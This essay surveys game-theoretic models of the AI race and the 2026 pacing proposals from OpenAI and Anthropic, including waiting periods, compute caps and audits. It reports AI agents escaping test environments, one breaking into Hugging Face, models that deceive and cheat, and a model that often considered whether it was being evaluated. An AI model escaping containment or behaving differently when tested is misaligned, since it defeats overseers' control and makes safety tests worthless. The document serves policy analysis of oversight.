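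An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a rule for when one game becomes the other. If, compared with a joint pause, disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, racing alone is worse than pausing together once the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent. In the second table, victory is worth 50 more than joint testing and disaster 250 less, so the threshold is about 17 per cent.

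### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let rivals choose how much safety to give up. Their model has four main variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

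Each team has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s, and the team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If μ, the maximum skill level, is large, skill usually decides the race. If μ is small, a team can win by taking fewer safety precautions.

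Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's victory. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster slightly more likely. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that value exceeds 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises because each team is less likely to win, so its own safety cuts are less likely to cause a disaster.

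The authors' formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams can use it to judge when taking risks will help them win. A team that knows it is weak can win only by neglecting safety. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to give up safety to stay ahead, and can take full precautions only if its lead is at least e. Teams with no information about capabilities cannot tell that the race is close.

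However, adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that has no need to take risks. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. With two teams, halving enmity cuts the 33 per cent in the table to 19 per cent and the 42 per cent to 23 per cent.

These results depend on strong assumptions: every precaution slows a team down, only the winner's precautions matter, and somebody is certain to build the AI. Teams choose once and cannot make agreements or inspect each other. A disaster is also never worse for a team than a hated rival's success, which rules out the second table above.

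In this model, knowledge of capabilities is harmful. Knowing a rival's *choice* is helpful in a stag hunt, because a state that can see its rival testing can safely test as well. An inspection would therefore be safer if it confirmed a pause without revealing how good the rival's models were.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States must race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. That argument assumes that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow.

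Rivals would therefore see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals had not grasped the stakes, but then it would have no reason to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but this is unlikely to work for something so large. Rivals might also hold back if they expected to win, but they would expect this only if the race were too close to leave time for safety. Better security could stop spies from stealing the results and erasing the American lead, but rivals would then have more reason to attack.

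An AI able to defeat armies would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. It would have to improve very quickly to give a decisive advantage before rivals could respond, and that speed would leave little time to develop controls. If its makers did keep control, the few people in charge would hold enormous power over their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

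Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those payoffs, a state needs to be only about 11 per cent confident of its rival's restraint for restraint to be its own better choice, compared with 80 per cent in the D = 200 table. This low threshold supports their claim that inspections could be far from perfect. They argue that their conclusion holds even if states only mildly prefer restraint, but a mild preference would require much better inspections.

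They expect such inspections to be possible because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or train with much less computing. Photographs of a data centre also do not show what it is computing, because companies can use the same chips to train new models and to serve customers.

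*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends modeling the race as a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control a future one. It defines a state's security as the state's own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Because this formula leaves out disaster, both sides unsurprisingly race. Still, a leader who thinks only a few years ahead might reason similarly.

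Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, raises a more serious objection by modelling a race already under way. The first state to deploy pays a cost I for a system worth V. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise both states lose D. In the winner-takes-all case, the other state gets nothing if the system is safe. Since both states risk losing D whichever one deploys, D doesn't affect the choice between deploying first and letting the other state do so. A state will therefore try to be first whenever πV is more than I. If π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 200, a state would rush to deploy a system worth just over 12.5, although deployment loses on average unless the system is worth at least 62.5. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", and a larger D makes it wider.

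In both tables, racing is worth 40 more than testing against a rival that is certain to race, however large D is. But this holds only if the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system at the same time, whatever the first state does. If one state's waiting encouraged the other to wait too, both would have more time for safety research, which raises π in Tan's model.

The outcome also depends on whether two racers are more dangerous than one. If each added an independent 20 per cent chance of disaster, the chance with both racing would be 36 per cent. Once D passed 200, each state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

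### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Katzke and Futerman see the risk of attack as a reason not to start a superintelligence project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using that risk as a deterrent, called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might secretly spoil its training runs, attack its computers over the internet or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres.

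Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they want states to say in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. That precedent is not very encouraging, because the United States did not attack and China tested a bomb in 1964.

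The first table helps show when such a threat would work. Suppose A races while B tests, and B then attacks A's project with a 50 per cent chance of success. If a successful attack leaves both with a payoff of zero, A's expected payoff from racing alone falls from 70 to 35. Joint testing would give A 50, so A will test if it believes the threat. But attacking raises B's own expected payoff only from −10 to −5. If war would lower B's payoff by 100, even a 5 per cent chance of starting one would cancel the gain. In the second table, B could accept up to a 20 per cent risk of war. The threat is therefore most believable from a state that expects the worst, and such a state may also attack on weak evidence.

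In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat deterrence as promising but warn of military escalation. They also doubt that sabotage could do more than slow AI development. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

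It would also be hard to agree on what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is a clear event, but an AI project becomes more dangerous gradually, perhaps in a data centre that also serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining these thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no purely technical solution.

States may also use sabotage when no one is bidding for dominance. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models a single round between the United States and China and finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side's best choice is to sabotage the other. Adding pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse of the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of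 an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, the centre of AI chip production, more likely to end in war.

### Unequal rivals and uncertain technology

The tables assume that the two states are equally advanced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, each state either pauses, which is treated as completely safe, or races, which brings a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if that state wins. The paper measures the harm from a catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the value of a safe victory, and examines how high C must be before each state would pause.

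Their formulas give the thresholds below for a winner-takes-all race. A "clear lead" means the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses, when C is above | Pauses even if its rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| A state with a clear lead | 0 | 1.4 |
| The state behind it | 3.6 | 16.4 |

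Equal rivals are in a stag hunt when C is between 1.6 and 8.9. Below that range both race, and above it both pause without needing to trust each other. When one state has a clear lead, it pauses once C passes 1.4, but the state behind keeps racing until C reaches 3.6 because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. Above 3.6 both pause without needing trust. A clear lead can therefore make a joint pause easier if both sides think a catastrophe would be bad enough.

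Roussel and colleagues also report that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible favours a pause. In their formulas, doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds for equal rivals from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. But one rival always wins in those formulas, so the uncertainty is about who will win, not whether superintelligence is possible.

The first table can also include the possibility that nobody can build the system. Suppose racing costs 10 more than testing whether the system works, and that an impossible system brings neither prize nor disaster. If the system is certain to work, racing alone is worth 60, which is still more than joint testing. If it has a 40 per cent chance of working, racing alone is worth 18 and joint testing 20, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. A feasibility test that raises the estimated chance of success can therefore restart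 a race. Similarly, in 1951 the Teller-Ulam design removed most of the scientific advisers' objections to the hydrogen bomb.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which the arrival date is uncertain. Two countries choose in every round whether to accelerate. Artificial general intelligence may arrive in any round and end the game. If it does not, both countries collect the returns from ordinary progress. Suppose a country that accelerates alone would be 10 points better off on average when the technology arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent per round, cooperation is stable as long as the slower path earns at least about 1.1 points more in each round without arrival. If the chance is 50 per cent, the slower path has to earn 10 points more.

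Believing that the technology is close makes it harder for countries to cooperate. Believing that it is far off makes cooperation easier only if slower development earns more in the meantime. Faster development may well earn more, because AI companies' customers switch so easily.

### Checking that a rival has paused

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds the cost of inspections. In his example, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. Either could cheat in secret. If inspectors catch the cheating soon enough, the other country resumes improving its AI and the cheater loses its advantage.

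A follower 6 months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes twice as long as the lag because about 81 per cent of the follower's early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and the follower has less of that knowledge left to learn as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding computers during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster.

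| Months into the pause when cheating starts | Months needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

Gan values undetected cheating at 3.2, cooperation at 2.5 and an open race at 1.0. With those payoffs, a country cannot expect to gain by cheating if inspectors have at least a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time. As the time available to catch cheating shrinks, inspectors have to work more intensively, which costs more. After 18.9 months, inspections cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it means that the agreement never starts.

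A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement with such a rival would be stable at Gan's original price for inspections.

Gan acknowledges that some of these payoffs are not based on evidence, so the dates are only illustrative. He also assumes that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking a paused leader, although in his simulation the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first. He takes the growth in computing as given, but a treaty that also limited new chips would slow that growth and push the dates back.

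The benefits of pausing depend just as much on the assumptions. In Gan's simulation, a 24-month joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 7 per cent if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. If the second country instead continues its programme after the first finishes, the chance with the same pause is 79 per cent.

### Leads, risks and beliefs

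Nobody knows how large the real lead is. Gan's six-month lag is close to Epoch AI's seven-month estimate for Chinese models, but that estimate compares released models. A pause depends on how fast a rival could catch up in secret, which also depends on its chips and how much it can copy.

The probability of disaster is even less certain. Roussel and colleagues use 15 per cent for racing, based on surveys of researchers, while Gan starts from a scenario that puts it at 75 per cent for a single country developing AI at full speed. Small differences can matter as much as large ones, and no existing method can measure the risk precisely enough to distinguish them. In the D = 200 table, the turning point was about 17 per cent, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma at 15 per cent, where racing alone is worth 55, and a stag hunt at 20 per cent.

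A race can also start when only one side thinks the risk is low. Suppose D is 200 and A puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent, but B puts it at 5 per cent. B expects a payoff of 85 from racing alone and will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too.

A developer's confidence in the safety of its own system can also lead it to deploy first. In Tan's example, a developer that thought its system was five percentage points safer than its rival's would deploy first even if the system was worth very little, because it would believe that doing so protected everyone.

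According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech. These statements are weak evidence because a leader might exaggerate the danger to persuade a rival to slow down. A small AI disaster would be harder to dismiss, but Tan doubts that it would stop a race, because the winner would still take the prize. In the second table, however, a warning that raised both sides' estimates from 15 to 20 per cent would make joint testing stable, provided each side also knew that the other had raised its estimate.

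## Slowing frontier AI to test it: the 2026 pacing proposals

Two leading AI companies slowed down in the second half of 2026, even though in the simplest models of an AI race, a developer that slows down alone loses to its rival. OpenAI twice paused some of its training, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. Their chief executives also called for *pacing*, which means slowing frontier AI development without stopping it, so that testing and safeguards can keep up.

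### The staff letter and OpenAI's pauses

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not call for a pause. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171.

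That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident, along with early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might cross the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever earns a high score. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that other training continued. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work.

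In the second, broader pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access from inside a restricted training environment. OpenAI had to repair that environment before it could safely test the models inside it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Neither pause covered the models that customers were already using.

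OpenAI showed that a company can pause for a week or two and then resume. But both pauses came after something had gone wrong, so they are weak evidence that a company would pause while its systems seemed to be working as intended.

### Amodei's two essays

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the industry to slow down before the next failure. He published his first essay on 12 September (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Second, the Hugging Face incident led him to fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

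He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models could deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers had something to study. Whether they do is a sound test for any pause, because a delay helps only if people learn or fix something during it.

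Under his plan, companies would first admit outside evaluators. Democratic governments and companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours. Jensen Huang disagreed, and officials in Washington called the idea a hoax. Huang had a commercial reason to object, because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers use. The executives who agreed gave up little, because the plan did not bind them.

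Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, was more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block their training, internal use or release.
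3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. Models that pass set levels of capability cannot proceed unless safety and security have improved to match.

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei still called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

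### The waiting period and Anthropic's own delays

Companies have used AI for years to write routine code and filter training data. At the other extreme, a model might one day build its successor without any human understanding how. Amodei thought AI could not yet do this but might soon, and he wanted a rule that would separate the two kinds of use. Under his proposal, a company that had finished training a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

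Anthropic adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Its researchers can still use older models for that work and the new one for safety and security. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment.

Anthropic separately delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. This postpones the model's creation, unlike the waiting period, which restricts what the company can do with a model it has already trained.

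| Measure | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Other training |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Service to customers |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Research with existing models |
| Anthropic, after each frontier model | Use of the new model to improve later ones, for 14 days | Safety work with the new model, and all work with older ones |
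| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models |

The pause in releases will last until Anthropic improves the software that detects misuse. No safety incident prompted the pretraining delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Amodei said the delay would continue if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that count does not show how many were serious.

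*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to making them safer, and was moving more than 100 others. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' abilities.

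### Why a 60-day wait buys about four months

Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His waiting period would probably add much less time. Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated its effect on the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In their simulations, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

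The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the best model that has already completed its own wait, which is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose a new model would make research 50 per cent faster. In a 60-day wait, the company makes 60 days of progress at the old speed instead of the equivalent of 90. It then needs 20 days at the new speed to make up the 30-day shortfall, so the wait delays it by 20 days. Over six generations of models, the delay would total 120 days.

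A rough calculation from present conditions gives a similar result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. If Anthropic stopped using AI for research for 60 days, it would do 60 days' worth of work instead of 102, and would then need about 25 days to catch up. A rule that barred only the newest model would cause a shorter delay at first, but the delay would grow as AI took over more of the research.

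Gould and Bostock used a model of AI development by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It takes the growth of computing power as given and assumes that AI gets rapidly better at choosing which experiments to run. The group expects AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. All of these assumptions are debatable. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a related model and made AI improve more slowly at judging whether a measured gain would matter in real use. That one change moved the predicted arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. This 20-month difference is almost five times the delay that Gould and Bostock attribute to a 60-day wait.

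In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These figures are close to Gould and Bostock's, but both sets come from the same family of models, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, so a law that covered only significantly stronger models would cause a shorter delay.

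Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay sets back the arrival of dangerous AI by only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Other research continues during the delay, so the eventual training run can use better methods. Amodei can still be right that the delay is substantial, because he was talking about competition. A company that reaches the market six weeks late could lose half of a three-month lead over its competitors, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

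In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by more than two days. At the rate for a 60-day wait, delaying it by a year would take a wait of almost six months. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that it could use to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would gain a year. In an example with a slightly looser limit, a company cuts that share from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent.

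*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) finds the two methods about equally good, with caps perhaps slightly ahead, and recommends using both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has little effect until AI does much of the research but more effect in the long term.

### Would slowing forfeit the lead?

Estimates of the American lead over China differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI compares released models and finds an average lead of seven months. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. The table compares each estimated delay with a seven-month lead and pessimistically assumes that Chinese developers would continue at their present speed.

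| Measure | Estimated delay | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | about 1% |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 17% |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 59% |
| 15% cap on research computing | about a year | 171% |

The comparison is approximate because the estimates refer to slightly different milestones, but it still shows why Amodei's plan is hard to carry out in one country. The United States could adopt either waiting period and keep some of its lead, but neither would gain the year or two he wanted. The cap might gain a year, but that is longer than the US lead.

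The assumption that China would keep its pace during an American slowdown may be too pessimistic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and worse methods to steal. If half of the slowdown passed to China, a year's delay would shorten the American lead by six months instead of twelve. Nobody has measured the share, and it would probably fall as Chinese companies made more discoveries of their own.

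Theft matters even more. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the lead is illusory if China can steal a model's weights overnight, and that American companies are not on course to keep out a determined state. If theft has a 50 per cent chance of erasing a seven-month lead, the expected lead is three and a half months. If a delay spent on security halved that chance, the United States would benefit as long as the delay shortened its lead by less than about 70 days. By that reckoning, a 14-day wait would be worthwhile, but a 60-day wait would not be unless it also slowed China.

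Parrack's main argument is that the important American advantage is in computing power, where he puts the ratio at about nine to one. More computers let a company run more experiments at once, though doubling them does not double the speed of research. He estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. An American company that lost its lead could therefore keep pace with less than a third of its computers and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

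Parrack's argument supports moderate pacing better than the strict cap. If the Chinese company spent 64 per cent of its computing power on research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, the American company would need to spend about 18 per cent of its own to match it, so a 15 per cent cap would leave it slightly behind. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computers while American companies remained rivals. If three equal Chinese companies merged their efforts, the American company's advantage would shrink from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times.

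All of this depends on limits on exporting advanced chips to China. If those controls failed, China could close the gap in computing power while the United States held itself back. Amodei wants to keep the controls, and he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on the subject, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Beijing has described the plan as a Cold War script. The description is hostile but has some basis, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States denies it the chips it needs to catch up. Denying China chips makes it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but it also gives China a reason to distrust an invitation to join.

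Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, he would restart research but go as slowly as possible without losing. The pause would use up part of the lead before anyone knew whether the talks would succeed. Lifland accepts that loss because he thinks the danger is much greater than Amodei does. In the race models, too, a worse disaster makes restraint more attractive.

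Parrack adds that rushing may not save time. By October, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, slowing down could add little time overall. This is plausible, but one company's problems over one summer do not show how often haste causes setbacks, and OpenAI remained among the leaders.

### Accusations of self-interest

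David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules for their own benefit, Axios reported in December. Large companies can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer that has just reached the frontier. A law might also let them slow down together, whereas a private agreement to do so could violate competition law.

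Other parts of the plan do not fit the accusation well. Companies far from the frontier would be exempt, and the waiting period would restrict the company with the strongest new model more than the rivals behind it. Mowshowitz also quotes Amodei's argument that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with a federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes, whereas a company looking for protection would normally want the opposite.

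Some critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down. Earlier in the year, when the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine. He said of Amodei, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead." Anthropic has since delayed a model and reassigned senior staff, which are real sacrifices. But it chose a 14-day wait after recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone, which The Straits Times saw as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

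Amodei can want a 60-day wait for the industry and accept only 14 days for Anthropic alone without hypocrisy, because a legal requirement would also hold back every rival within the law's reach. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. If the company lengthens its wait while its rivals do nothing, doubts about its sincerity will be harder to sustain.

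### What tests would have to show

A waiting period gives testers time, but it ends on a fixed date whatever the tests find. Unless another rule prevented it, a developer could use a model that did badly to work on its successor on day 61. The second and fifth parts of Amodei's outline would supply such a rule by letting the government block a model.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during its September pause, proposes that companies produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. The documents would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of past misbehaviour. Ideally they would amount to *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring unexpected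 behaviour.

A useful standard would name a kind of misbehaviour, the highest acceptable rate and the conditions of the test. Suppose a regulator wanted 95 per cent confidence that a model would attack an outside computer in fewer than one task in 100,000. The company would have to run about 300,000 tasks without an attack. By running many copies of the model at once, it could do this in 60 days at 5,000 tasks a day, or in 14 days at more than 21,000 a day.

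The number would mean little, though, if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and reported in December that, in 96 per cent of cases, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. A clean record under those conditions is weak evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use. Testers would also have to make tests hard to tell from real work, or look inside the model for signs of what was driving its behaviour.

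Some faults also take time to appear, however many computers the testers have. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists problems with swarms, long tasks and memory, and suggests that the minimum testing period should grow as models improve. If a group of agents needs a month to complete a project, testers can watch the whole project only twice in 60 days, and can't watch all of it even once in 14 days.

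In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes forbidding companies to use a model to build its successor until the public has been using the model for at least 90 days. Outsiders could then find faults that the company had missed or chosen not to disclose. But a release gives criminals access to the model, and Anthropic has paused its releases because its defences against misuse are not good enough. Patel's rule suits models whose main danger is that they might behave badly unprompted, but it would be reckless for a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

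Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but expects constant disputes over how it uses that power, because the science of measuring the risks models pose is immature. He therefore prefers limits on computing power, which do not require anyone to judge whether a model is safe. Such limits are easier to enforce than a safety standard, but the next model would not be proven safe just because a limit had expired.

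The companies also need computing power for safety research, and they could take it from customers instead of from work on new models. Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51 per cent in the model, without delaying any new capability. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Also cutting capability research lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point under the best rule Gan tested.

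That result is awkward for supporters of pacing and conflicts with Larsen and Dean's plan to give customers *more* computing power. But Gan's figures depend on how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows. They also apply when a regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how late any capability can arrive. Even in his most favourable case, the chance of catastrophe is still 14 per cent, far more than any regulator would accept for an aircraft or a power station.

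### How outsiders could check

The *embedded evaluators* Amodei proposes would work inside a company, as bank supervisors sometimes do. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps across the industry.

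Annawang describes how a waiting period could work. During training, a company saves successive versions of a model. Before using one for anything except safety testing, it would calculate a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's weights, and file it with an auditor. The wait would start on the filing date. It might be 10 days at first and rise to 90, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

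This design would also prevent a company from avoiding a rule about "significantly" stronger models by making many small improvements. Annawang would compare each version with the last model that had completed its wait, so small gains would eventually add up and trigger a new wait.

A hash can prove which model a company registered and when, but it cannot rule out that the company is also running another model on computers that no auditor watches. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every pacing rule therefore requires companies to report how they use their computers, with outside auditors checking the reports. Auditors would need to distinguish between computing used for research, safety work and serving customers. The hardest cases would be jobs with two purposes, such as using a new model to find faults in training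 software.

For its November assessment, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and reached a conclusion about the company's speed that outsiders could not have reached from published models. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers must trust METR's judgement on the central question. Giving a government agency the right to see the full evidence would reduce this problem without making the company's methods public.

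The system would also need evaluators independent enough to report bad results. An evaluator that works inside a company at its invitation can lose access, and one with few other clients might hesitate to recommend a long delay. Amodei's proposed law would help by making access compulsory, especially if someone other than the company chose and paid the evaluators.

### Government tests and talks with China

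Compulsory government testing remains a proposal in the United States. On 4 December, the newsletter Transformer counted three major bills on frontier AI in Congress. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Testing before release would still miss the period Amodei worries about most, when a company is privately using a new model to build the next one. The Pentagon wants new commercial models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to repeat any tests for military use.

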